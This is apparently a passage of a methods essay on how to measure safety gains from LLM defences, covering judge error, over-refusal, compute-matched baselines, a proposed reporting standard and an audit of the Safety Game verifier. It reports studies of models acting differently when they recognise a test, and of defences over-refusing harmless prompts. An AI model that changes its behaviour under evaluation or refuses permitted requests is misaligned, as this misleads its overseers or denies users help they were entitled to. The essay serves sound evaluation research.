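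The critic scaffold's effect looks much less certain. The scaffold was slightly but significantly worse than a direct answer in the main analysis, yet it significantly improved safety in 74.2% of versions on the wider curve. A paper could have supported either conclusion by reporting only one of these analyses.

The developer could score the invented test in 16 ways by combining two judges, two treatments of partial refusals, two treatments of unreadable answers, and the prompt set with and without near-duplicates. If the gain ranges from 6 to 9 points across these versions, the scoring choices hardly matter, but if it ranges from 1 to 9, the report should name the choice responsible for the spread. The developer should still register one version in advance as the main result.

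The share of significant versions in a specification curve isn't a significance test, because all the versions use the same answers. A curve also covers only the choices someone thought to include. Gringras's plan listed 29 choices, and neither curve covers them all. A specification curve didn't reveal the bug with the letter "I", because every version used the same faulty labels.

### A procedure for checking the judge

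The first step is to hide which system produced each answer. The developer gives every answer a random code, removes traces such as the heading "Revised version", and mixes the two systems' answers before scoring. Gringras did this for the answers that a language model judged. Warnings and other text that a user would see should stay, because they are part of the answer. Style may still reveal which system wrote an answer, so the developer can ask someone to guess the source of a few dozen answers. If they are right far more than half the time, the judge may be able to tell the systems apart too.

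The judge should see the whole answer. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers have no common standard for answer length, and that some cut every answer to a fixed number of tokens. If the scaffold puts a long warning first, a judge that reads only the opening may miss the harmful part. The judge should also be a different model from the scaffold's critic, since a judge with the same blind spots will miss the same problems.

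Next, people label a sample of answers from each system without knowing which system wrote each answer or how the judge scored it. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for every new attack or defence. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. In the example with no true gain, the judge flags 22 of every 100 answers from the first system, of which 18 are unsafe, and 16 of every 100 from the second, of which 12 are unsafe. Checking only the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but leave a false gain of 6 points, because the judge passed 6 more unsafe answers per 100 from the second system than from the first.

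A sample of both kinds gives the true rate directly:

true rate = share flagged × share of flagged that are unsafe + share passed × share of passed that are unsafe

The corrected unsafe rate for the undefended model is 0.22 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.026, or 20%. For the scaffold, it is 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095, also 20%, so the false gain disappears. In a test with 1,000 prompts, a developer who labelled 100 passed answers from each system would expect to find about 3 unsafe ones for the undefended model and 10 for the scaffold, which is only borderline evidence of a difference. With 200 from each, the expected counts would be about 5 and 19, which is much clearer evidence.

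Human labels aren't perfect either. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. If two people label each answer and a third settles disagreements, how often the first two agree shows how clear the definition of "unsafe" is.

A second judge helps find answers that need a closer look. The developer runs both judges on every answer, reports the gain under each, and has people read the answers on which the judges disagree. Because both judges can be wrong about the same answer, people should also label a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

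Finally, someone should read the raw prompts and responses from both systems, including the scaffold's intermediate calls. This can reveal missing answer options, cut-off text or a critic that never suggests a change. The 14 prompts whose labels changed are the most informative, because a prompt counts as a fix if the judge flags an unsafe baseline answer but misses an unsafe revised one. Suppose a blind reader of all 28 answers finds that 4 of the 11 fixes are still unsafe and confirms the 3 breaks. That leaves 7 fixes and 3 breaks, so the gain from those prompts falls from 8 points to 4, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.34.

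## Check that the gain is not just more refusing and that it holds beyond the benchmark

Even if every label is correct, the scaffold may have cut unsafe answers simply by refusing more. A program that refuses 40% of all prompts at random also cuts the unsafe answers from 20 to 12, so we can't tell it from a careful critic by the unsafe rate alone. But the program also refuses more harmless prompts. If the undefended model refuses 8% of them, the program refuses those and 40% of the other 92%, which raises over-refusal to about 45%.

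*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from tests of its own defence, which adjusts a model's internal computation as the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method blocked 97% of attacks and refused 1.4% of harmless prompts. With either of two components removed, it still blocked about 94% of attacks but refused 78% or 83% of harmless prompts, depending on which was removed. Refusing prompts at random at those rates would have blocked 85 to 89% of attacks.

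### Compare at equal over-refusal

Most methods have a setting that trades the unsafe rate against the over-refusal rate, such as a filter's threshold or the number of samples in the any-refusal rule. The developer should run each method at several settings and plot the two rates against each other.

Suppose the invented test also has 100 harmless prompts. The undefended model always refuses four of them and refuses each of another eight half the time, which gives the 8% above. The scaffold refuses 10 of the 100.

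| System | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | 8% |
| Two samples, refuse if either refuses | 14% | 10% |
| Three samples, refuse if any refuses | 11% | 11% |
| Scaffold | 12% | 10% |
| Random refusal of 40% | 12% | 45% |

On the plot, random refusal follows a straight line from the undefended model to a system that refuses everything. Any method above that line is worse than refusing at random. The scaffold is far below it, but the sampling rule is a harder test. At 10% over-refusal, the rule leaves 14 unsafe answers, so the scaffold's advantage is 2 points instead of 8, and confirming a gain that small can take thousands of prompts. If no baseline setting has the same over-refusal rate as the scaffold, the developer can pick between two settings at random for each prompt, which gives any point on the line between them.

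Some papers combine the two rates into one score. Dang and colleagues subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks blocked. On Qwen3-14B, their defence blocked 6.4 percentage points more attacks and refused 4.5 points more harmless prompts, so the score rose by 1.9. That counts as an improvement only if blocking one more attack in 100 is worth refusing one more harmless prompt in 100, but most services get far more harmless requests than attacks.

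Both rates need confidence intervals. If the scaffold newly refuses four of 100 harmless prompts and newly answers two, over-refusal rises by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 7. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on each side takes about 570 harmless prompts. Benchmarks such as XSTest use harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the developer also needs a set of ordinary requests. These are easy to collect, and finding no new refusals in 3,000 of them would rule out a rise of more than about 0.1 points.

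An over-refusal rate can also hide inconsistent behaviour. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts and looked for refusals that conflicted with the model's answers to similar wordings. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of prompts, but by the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure is indirect because it combines differences in wording with differences in the model's confidence, but users will probably notice if a model refuses one wording of a request and helps with another.

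### Sixteen defences on a small model

Mia and colleagues compared 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. They also ran nine kinds of attack on 50 other harmful requests. The table shows nine of the defences.

| Defence | Unsafe, plain prompts | Over-refusal | Accuracy | Seconds per response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 94.4% | 13.6 | 34.0% |
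| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 6.4% | 95.3% | 15.5 | 5.1% |
| Self-Eval | 3.5% | 5.2% | 95.6% | 14.4 | 17.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 22.0% | 86.9% | 14.7 | 6.4% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% | 17.6% | 90.2% | 14.3 | 6.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 46.8% | 74.0% | 19.2 | 21.1% |
| JBShield | 0% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 11.0 | 3.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.4% | 14.2 | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 10.0% | 90.7% | 59.3 | 20.0% |
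| Aligner | 23.8% | 16.4% | 80.4% | 93.5 | 4.2% |

Five of the 16 defences gave no unsafe answers to the plain prompts, but they refused between 17.6% and 100% of the harmless prompts. Their zero scores are weak evidence because the undefended model gave only about five unsafe answers, too few for any defence to show a significant gain. JBShield's zero is even weaker evidence, because adding random refusals to the undefended model until it matched JBShield's over-refusal rate would have blocked all five about half the time.

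The data can show some kinds of harm from these defenses. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, gave about 16 unsafe answers. The exact test gives p below 0.03 for that comparison alone, whichever prompts those were. Goal Prioritization, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, refused 44 harmless prompts compared with 20 for the undefended model, also a clear difference. Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own answer, refused 13, but the totals alone don't show whether that is significantly fewer than 20.

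SafeProbing, Goal Prioritization and Self-Reminder let through 23, 28 and 29 of the 450 attack attempts, compared with 153 for the undefended model. Those three results are too close to rank, but the methods differ more in over-refusal, refusing 16, 44 and 55 of 250 harmless prompts, respectively. SafeProbing therefore has the best case for a real gain, with far fewer successful attacks than the undefended model and no sign of extra refusals. The attacks reuse the same 50 requests, but a gap this large from the undefended model is unlikely to be luck.

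A system that refuses too much can look better than it is on both accuracy and speed. Prompt Guard's 44.4% accuracy comes from refusing everything on a benchmark where 200 of 450 prompts are harmful. If 90% of the prompts were harmful, the same behaviour would score 90%. JBShield looks faster than no defence, presumably because it stops so many requests before the model writes an answer.

### A comparison on a larger model

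In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their defence and several others on Qwen2.5-72B. DoubtProbe has a model break the request into parts, rebuild it from those parts and check whether anything important went missing. A separate check screens for harmful intent. The harmless set had 805 ordinary instructions and 775 suspicious-looking ones, several times as many prompts as Mia and colleagues used. They averaged attack success over nine sets of harmful prompts.

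| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal | Attack success with random refusal at the same over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | 23.7% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| RAIN | 8.3% | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| LlamaGuard2 | 2.6% | 59.1% | 9.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 8.0% | 80.9% | 4.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% | 0.9% |

LlamaGuard3 did worse than random refusal would have. SmoothLLM had the lowest attack success rate, but it refused nearly every user and took about 14 times as long as the undefended model.

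Seven of the nine harmful sets have 100 prompts or fewer. On several of them, DoubtProbe and Goal Prioritization differ by a single prompt, which is no evidence that either is better. The gap is convincing on the 2,600 prompts that hide requests in code, where attack success was 0.1% for DoubtProbe and 7.1% for Goal Prioritization. The average gives every set equal weight, so one set of 100 prompts accounts for 39% of the undefended model's average attack success. There is also a clear difference on the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, where DoubtProbe refused about 12 and RAIN refused none. The timings come from only five harmful and five harmless prompts, which is enough to show that SmoothLLM is slow but not to rank defences that add 16% and 22% to the time.

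SmoothLLM refused 10% of harmless prompts in one comparison and 96% in the other. The models and prompts differ, but such a high refusal rate suggests that the settings or the code differ too. LlamaGuard has a similar discrepancy. In Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), filters from that family passed 97 to 99% of harmless prompts and caught at most 22% of harmful ones. Developers who want to use a published defence should measure its over-refusal in their own system.

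### New prompts, languages and tasks

A narrow interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. Young cites success rates near 100% for attackers who adapted to leading models, so a good result on fixed prompts is weak evidence that a defence will stop someone who can study it and adapt.

Ordinary new prompts can also cause a large drop. Young ran ten filters on public benchmark prompts and on 145 new ones, mostly harmful requests presented as professional work. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points, far too small to explain the gap. One of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects the filters had seen public prompts in training, but the new prompts may be harder.

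Mia and colleagues' results show that even the ranking of defences can change between plain harmful prompts and attacks. Aligner, which has a second model rewrite the answer, was the worst of the 16 defences on plain harmful prompts but among the best against attacks. Robust Aligned refused every harmless XSTest prompt but still let 6.7% of attacks through.

Language can matter as much as the type of attack. In Dang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a defence called Jailbreak Antidote blocked all of one kind of automated attack but only 44% of multilingual ones. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a finding that harmful content was about three times as likely in languages with little training data, even when users weren't trying to attack the model. The gap is sometimes small. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026)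 found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly, and the filter in *CREST* (2025) scored nearly as well on low-resource languages it hadn't trained on as on those it had.

Over-refusal can change with language too. The main remaining error of the multilingual filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is flagging harmless text because it uses a non-Latin script. A developer who translates only the harmful prompts could mistake this error for better safety, so the harmless prompts need translating too.

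A model that uses tools can do harm before it writes its final answer. Mia and colleagues attacked the planning of an agent, a model that plans and acts in several steps. Self-Eval cut unsafe final answers from 11.5% to zero, but over 90% of the agent's plans were still unsafe. The percentages suggest about 52 tasks, which would mean that unsafe answers fell from six to none, just enough to be statistically significant. A company whose agent can send email or spend money would need to count unsafe actions as well as unsafe answers.

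### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful prompts in several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts and with 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer. That 4.8-point fall is more than half the invented scaffold's gain. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real, so the models may have been reacting to any sign that the answer mattered, not specifically to a test. The effect varied between models, and only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change.

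Other studies look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, because the most obviously dangerous episodes may make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

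Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cause from correlation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found neurons in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was being tested. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values almost eliminated such remarks and also made the model refuse less. The change in remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. If safety falls when an experiment suppresses test recognition, the intervention may therefore also be suppressing refusal directly.

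*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. It cites one study that found little causal effect in open reasoning models and another in which recognition increased refusals by Kimi K2.5. The kind of test the model infers may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it interpreted the user as testing its abilities rather than its limits.

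If models recognize that they are being tested, the measured gain could be distorted in either direction. It will be too small if the undefended model behaves better in tests, because the scaffold then has fewer unsafe answers to fix, and too large if the critic is stricter in tests. The developer can check for this by rewording some of the prompts to look like real users' requests and comparing the gain on both versions. This can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because Nayan and colleagues found that models' internal signals of a test often remained after the prompts were rewritten.

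### Whether a modest gain is worth having

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful, because many people who ask for something harmful will probably try once and give up. Suppose 90% of the people who send the invented test's harmful prompts try once and 10% try ten times. Based on the earlier figures for repeated tries, 21.2% of the whole group would get an unsafe answer without the scaffold and 13.9% would with it. The scaffold cuts the share by about 35%, even though it barely hinders the people who try ten times.

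How much the scaffold helps depends on who causes the harm. Casual users may cause most of the harm from a shoplifting guide, so preventing 35% of the unsafe answers is worthwhile. But that reduction is almost irrelevant for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because the few users who persist matter far more. A company could reasonably turn the scaffold on to reduce harm from casual users, but it shouldn't treat the same result as evidence that a model with dangerous abilities is safe to release.

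The effect on other users also matters. If a service gets 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the scaffold raises over-refusal on ordinary requests by 0.1 percentage points, it wrongly refuses about 12 people for each unsafe answer it prevents. That may be justified if it prevents serious harm, but probably not if it keeps shoplifting tips from someone who could find them with a search engine.

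## What a report of a safety gain should contain

A company can weigh a scaffold's benefits against its drawbacks only if the developer has published both, and many papers report too little to allow this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that readers can't easily tell which of the other papers' reported differences are noise, although this doesn't mean that all of them are.

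The papers also give little evidence about wider populations of prompts. In 12.3% of them, all the test items came from whatever was readily available, and in another 27.0% some did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. When test items are chosen because they were easy to find, a confidence interval applies to prompts of that kind, which may not resemble what users send.

Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, measured alignment, and papers that propose a defence may report their results differently from papers that introduce a benchmark. The best available count for safety research is much smaller. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for five practices:

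| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations in substance | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

Navaie alone coded the papers, which cover alignment research in general, not inference-time defences. The last row shows that more than a quarter of alignment papers could have an independent check, though these aren't the norm.

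Navaie also scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on a longer list of practices. All eight scored zero for a structured account of uncertainty and for full reporting of failures and conflicts of interest. The published averages for independent verification are 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups, although Navaie writes that they were near zero in every group. The papers in those three groups had probably released enough material for someone else to attempt a replication.

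In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo finds that when AI companies put error bars on their charts at all, the bars usually show one standard error, which gives only about 68% confidence. The evaluation group METR is the one exception Arawjo found. In the invented test, such bars would run from 16 to 24% for the undefended model and from 9 to 15% for the scaffold. Because the bars don't overlap, the scaffold looks clearly better, although the exact test gives p = 0.057.

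### What existing checklists cover

The table compares five published lists of what a good evaluation needs with the main sources of false or misleading gains. One list, from *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), is a ten-item minimum for computing research in general.

| Source of a false gain | Kamoi and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | Fiedler | Navaie | Krishnamachari |
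|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky prompts | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Lucky runs | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Extra computation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Tuning on the test set | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Judge error | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| More refusing | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |

The five lists cover tuning and over-refusal least. None includes the number of versions of the method the developer tried, and only Beyer and colleagues ask for over-refusal rates. They also want researchers to match the effort that goes into attacks, but don't ask the same for defences. Kamoi and colleagues require anyone who claims that self-correction beats other methods to compare it with a strong baseline that uses comparable compute.

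A developer could therefore meet the recommendations of Kamoi and colleagues with one lucky run on 50 prompts, and those of Beyer and colleagues with a scaffold that does no better than drawing three samples and applying a refusal rule.

Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the critic's feedback directly. In the invented test, the developer would count how many of the 20 unsafe drafts the critic flags. If it flags only two, it can't be responsible for 11 fixes. Their separate list for negative results requires strong prompts for the self-correction step, because a failure with a careless prompt doesn't show that critics don't work.

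Fiedler wants reports to state which kinds of randomness an interval covers. If the judge turns out to be poor, the researcher should weaken the claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Official and conference rules mostly address other problems. According to Navaie, the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires code, data and settings. Other people can then rerun a test, but if its baseline was unfair, they will get the same unfair result. Navaie also compared the proposed code with NIST's risk-management framework, an ISO standard and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Navaie concludes that an organisation could comply with all three and still produce research that scores poorly, because they govern how organisations manage risk, not how researchers support a claim. NIST's separate statistical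 guidance on benchmarks is closer to what a safety test needs.

### A proposed standard

The following standard combines these lists with the statistical evidence. No conference or agency has adopted it. Its round numbers are judgements, and a developer who has a reason to can use others.

| Item | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, the attacks, the comparison and the smallest gain that matters, all fixed before the test | A safer system, a useful critic and a gain on new prompts need different evidence |
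| Prompts | Enough for 80% power at that gain, with their source, how the developer selected them and which ones are related | With 100 prompts and one run, a test misses a real 8-point gain about half the time |
| Set-up | Model version, full prompts, temperature, chat template and numerical precision | Small differences in set-up can change the unsafe rate by more than 8 points |
| Runs | Five per system at the temperature users get, and the unsafe rate after several tries | In the invented test, five runs halve the standard error of the gain |
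| Paired result | Number of fixes and breaks, and a 95% interval for the difference | A fall from 20 to 12 can have a p-value of 0.008 or 0.22 |
| Computation | All input and output tokens, and the result of a simple baseline that uses as many | Three samples and a refusal rule leave 11 unsafe answers |
| Cause | A neutral-review control of similar length, if the developer credits the critic | Any second look at an answer may help |
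| Tuning | Number of versions tried, for the baseline as well as the method | The best of 20 useless versions looks 4.6 points safer |
| Held-out result | One frozen version, tested on prompts that nobody used for tuning | The score on the tuning prompts is too good on average |
| Judge | Blind human labels for about 100 answers per system, including some the judge passed, and error rates for each system | A judge that misses more in revised answers can create a 6-point gain from nothing |
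| Over-refusal | Rates with intervals on suspicious-looking and ordinary harmless prompts | Refusing 40% of prompts at random also cuts 20 to 12 |
| Outputs | The label and token count for every prompt and run, and the text where it is safe to publish | Readers can then recompute everything above |

The set-up row is there because set-up choices can change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71 to 85%. The rate fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A developer who copies a baseline figure from another paper could mistake a difference like this for the effect of a scaffold.

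Publishing every answer can be dangerous if some contain working instructions for serious harm. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, from full release to delayed release, with a public record of what the researchers withheld and why. For a safety scaffold, the developer could publish all the labels and token counts and share the harmful texts only with vetted reviewers. Anyone could then check the statistics, and the reviewers could also check the judge's decisions.

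### Match the evidence to the claim

Requiring the whole table for every experiment would discourage people from trying new ideas. The developer can do less if the claim is modest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | "A safety critic may help this model" | Claim, set-up, fixes and breaks with an interval, number of versions tried, a rough over-refusal rate |
| Comparative | "The scaffold beats repeated sampling at equal cost" | The whole table |
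| Fit for a deployment decision | "This scaffold will make our service safer" | The whole table, plus the company's own kinds of requests and languages, attackers who adapt to the defence, and a held-out test run by another team |

Navaie's code has a similar scale, with four tiers. Early conceptual work needs little more than clearly labelled conjectures, while claims used to justify deployment must meet all eight of the code's principles. One tier below deployment, the code already requires an independent or adversarial check for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure. That is reasonable for a defence that stops models from helping with weapons, but excessive for a first test on shoplifting guides.

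Krishnamachari contrasts weak and strong reports of the same experiment. In the weak one, a new way of scheduling computer jobs is simply 60% faster. The strong one gives the number of runs, the gain under each load and the conditions under which the advantage shrinks. For the invented test, "self-critique cuts unsafe answers by 40%" is the weak version. If the developer had picked the critic from five wordings on the same prompts, a better one would be:

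*In one run on 100 harmful prompts, the scaffold fixed 11 unsafe answers and broke 3 safe ones, a gain of 8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.2, exact p = 0.057). The critic is the best of five wordings tried on these prompts, so the gain is probably too high. Three samples with a refusal rule would leave about 11 unsafe answers, compared with the scaffold's 12. Over-refusal rose from 8 to 10 in 100.*

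This is an exploratory result. It justifies a larger test on new prompts, but not a claim that the scaffold works.

### An audit of *Safety Game*

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes a verifier that picks among several candidate answers. The paper suits an audit because it reports results for many settings and uses human safety labels in one of its main tests.

The method gives each candidate answer a score for helpfulness and a score for risk, both measured relative to a plain refusal. It then gives each answer a probability, πᵢ, by solving

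maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

where Mᵢ is the answer's extra helpfulness, Δᵢ its extra risk and T the risk budget. A simple filter rejects every answer above a fixed risk threshold. Here the limit applies to the average risk, so a borderline answer can stay in the mix if the others are safe enough.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested selection rules on 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each request comes with 16 ready-made answers from various models, and people have labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Every selection rule used the same risk scores from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety filter from Meta. A separate model graded the safe answers from 1 to 3 for how informative they were.

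| Selection rule | Safe choices | Unsafe choices | Quality of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the safest score | 436 | 4 | 1.99 |
| Safety Game, chosen budget | 419 | 21 | 2.11 |
| Safety Game, stricter budget | 436 | 4 | 2.01 |
| Strictest filter, then the most helpful answer | 392 or 338 | 48 or 102 | – |

The paper's main claim from this test is that Safety Game makes 81 more safe choices than the best filter. That lead is based on the text, which gives 338 safe choices for the filter, but the table of filter results gives 392, which would reduce the lead to 27. Safety Game would still be significantly better, even in the least favourable case, where the two rules never made an unsafe choice on the same request. Safety Game would then have chosen safely on all 48 requests where the filter did not, and unsafely on 21 where the filter chose safely. With those counts, the exact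 McNemar test gives p of about 0.002, and the interval for the gain is 2.5 to 9.8 points.

Choosing the answer with the safest score does better still, with only 4 unsafe choices. This difference is also significant (p < 0.001), no matter how the choices overlap. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that Safety Game makes fewer safe choices than this rule, but argue that its more informative refusals make up for this. At the stricter budget, however, where both rules make 436 safe choices, Safety Game's advantage in quality shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.02. So nearly all of the improvement in quality came with 17 extra unsafe answers.

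The number of unsafe answers also depends on how a company runs the method. The published algorithm draws an answer at random using the probabilities πᵢ, which gives an expected unsafe rate of 15.5%, or about 68 of the 440 requests. The count of 21 presumably comes from always taking the most probable answer. The strictest filter, at 10.9%, is safer than Safety Game by the expected rate.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also report an expected unsafe rate of 15.7% for the safest-score rule, and conclude that Safety Game carries slightly less risk. A rule that always takes the safest-scored answer and is wrong on 4 of 440 requests has an unsafe rate of 0.9%, so the 15.7% must describe another version of the rule.

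The paper does well on several items in the standard and poorly on others:

| Item | Evidence in *Safety Game* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 440 harmful requests, enough to detect a gain of 6 points over the filter | Met |
| Runs | The candidate answers are fixed, but a real service would generate new ones each time | Partly met |
| Paired result | The totals put limits on the p-value and the interval | Partly met |
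| Computation | All rules choose from the same answers with the same risk scores, but there is no single-answer baseline | Partly met |
| Tuning | Results for 12 budgets and 7 filter thresholds | Met for this test |
| Held-out result | Tuning on a small development set, but the chosen budget also has the best quality of five graded on the 440 requests | Unclear |
| Judge | Human safety labels for all 7,040 candidate answers | Met for safety |
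| Over-refusal | 3 needless refusals in 100 harmless prompts, compared with none for two simpler rules | Partly met |

Three refusals in 100 are too few to show that Safety Game refuses more than the other rules, but the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 1% to 8.5%. A service with a million harmless requests a day could refuse between 10,000 and 85,000 of them. Showing that the method doesn't over-refuse ordinary requests would require a much larger test.

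The test also can't show how much safer any one model would become, because the 16 answers come from several models. In a separate test, five models scored the same ready-made answers themselves. With LLaMA-2-7B, Safety Game's expected unsafe rate was 5.1%, against 27.2% for the best rival rule. With Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 41.5%, the worst of seven rules. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that their method was best in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, including two ties.

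The evidence supports the claim that the method is safer than a filter that uses the same scores, though its lead may be a third of the one reported. The evidence isn't enough to claim that the method is the safest way to use those scores, or to decide whether to deploy it.

### Is the standard too expensive?

Testing on ordinary harmful prompts takes modest compute and labelling time. Suppose the developer tests the scaffold, the three-sample baseline and the neutral-review control on 170 held-out prompts, five times each. Each prompt takes nine calls per run, because the first of the three samples can also serve as the undefended answer, so the total is 170 × 5 × 9 = 7,650 calls. At a minute per answer, labelling 100 answers from each of two systems takes a little over three hours. Over-refusal also takes little effort to measure, as Beyer and colleagues point out, because a harmless prompt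 needs no attack.

Automated attacks make large tests harder to run. With default settings, GCG evaluates the model 256,000 times for a single prompt, so 170 prompts would need about 44 million evaluations. A university group may have to use fewer prompts and make a weaker claim. But Beyer and colleagues note that when tests use small, hand-picked subsets, later researchers must rerun every baseline on their own subset to make a fair comparison, so the field as a whole may use more computation.

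A small sample can be enough to show a large effect. Beyer and colleagues cite an attack study that was convincing with only 50 prompts. When the effect is large, the developer can use fewer prompts and runs but still needs controls. Prompt Guard, for example, had an unsafe rate of zero because it refused everything, and a larger sample would make that result look even more convincing.

Beyer and colleagues also discuss the objection that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved greatly while researchers criticised the standard scores for disagreeing with human perception. This is less reassuring for safety, because anyone can see that a picture looks better, but a company may not notice that its filter misses one harmful request in 1,000 until someone has used the answer.

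### Rituals and empty checklists

The standard sets no p-value threshold, because rules about statistics can come to be followed mechanically. In the invented test, the exact p-value was 0.057. If one of the three answers that the scaffold broke had stayed safe, the p-value would have been 0.022, and many readers would have called the scaffold a success, although only one answer in 100 had changed. The standard instead requires a report to give an interval for the gain and the smallest gain that matters. If that smallest gain is 5 points, an interval of 0.8 to 15.2 means that the developer needs more data, whether the p-value is above or below 0.05.

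People tend to treat everything inside an error bar as possible and everything outside it as impossible. Arawjo suggests bars that fade gradually beyond the 95% interval. People also tend to assume that two results don't differ significantly if their 95% bars touch, but bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. For two systems tested on the same prompts, it is better to plot the paired difference with a single interval.

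A more serious worry is that researchers will fill in the checklist without changing how they work. Navaie's surveys give some reason to expect this. Nine of the ten papers in one sample discussed their limitations, which takes only a paragraph, but none of the eight in the other gave a structured account of what remained uncertain. Navaie proposes several safeguards, including random checks of published material, a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent testing, and disclosure of any access to models that other researchers don't have. The lottery is useful because developers can't predict which claims will be tested.

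Nobody knows yet whether these safeguards work. Navaie plans a trial to compare research done under the code with research done under existing norms, and until it is done describes the code as a proposal, not a validated intervention. Publishing the label for every prompt is probably the most useful requirement, because it lets readers count the fixes and breaks themselves. The labels would also have shown whether the filter in *Safety Game* made 338 or 392 safe choices.

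Individual developers have little reason to adopt careful reporting before their rivals do, because a careful report takes more work and usually shows a smaller gain than a rival's careless one. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make guidelines mandatory and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them, with separate guidelines for each subfield so that researchers take them seriously. Navaie wants funders to reserve 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.
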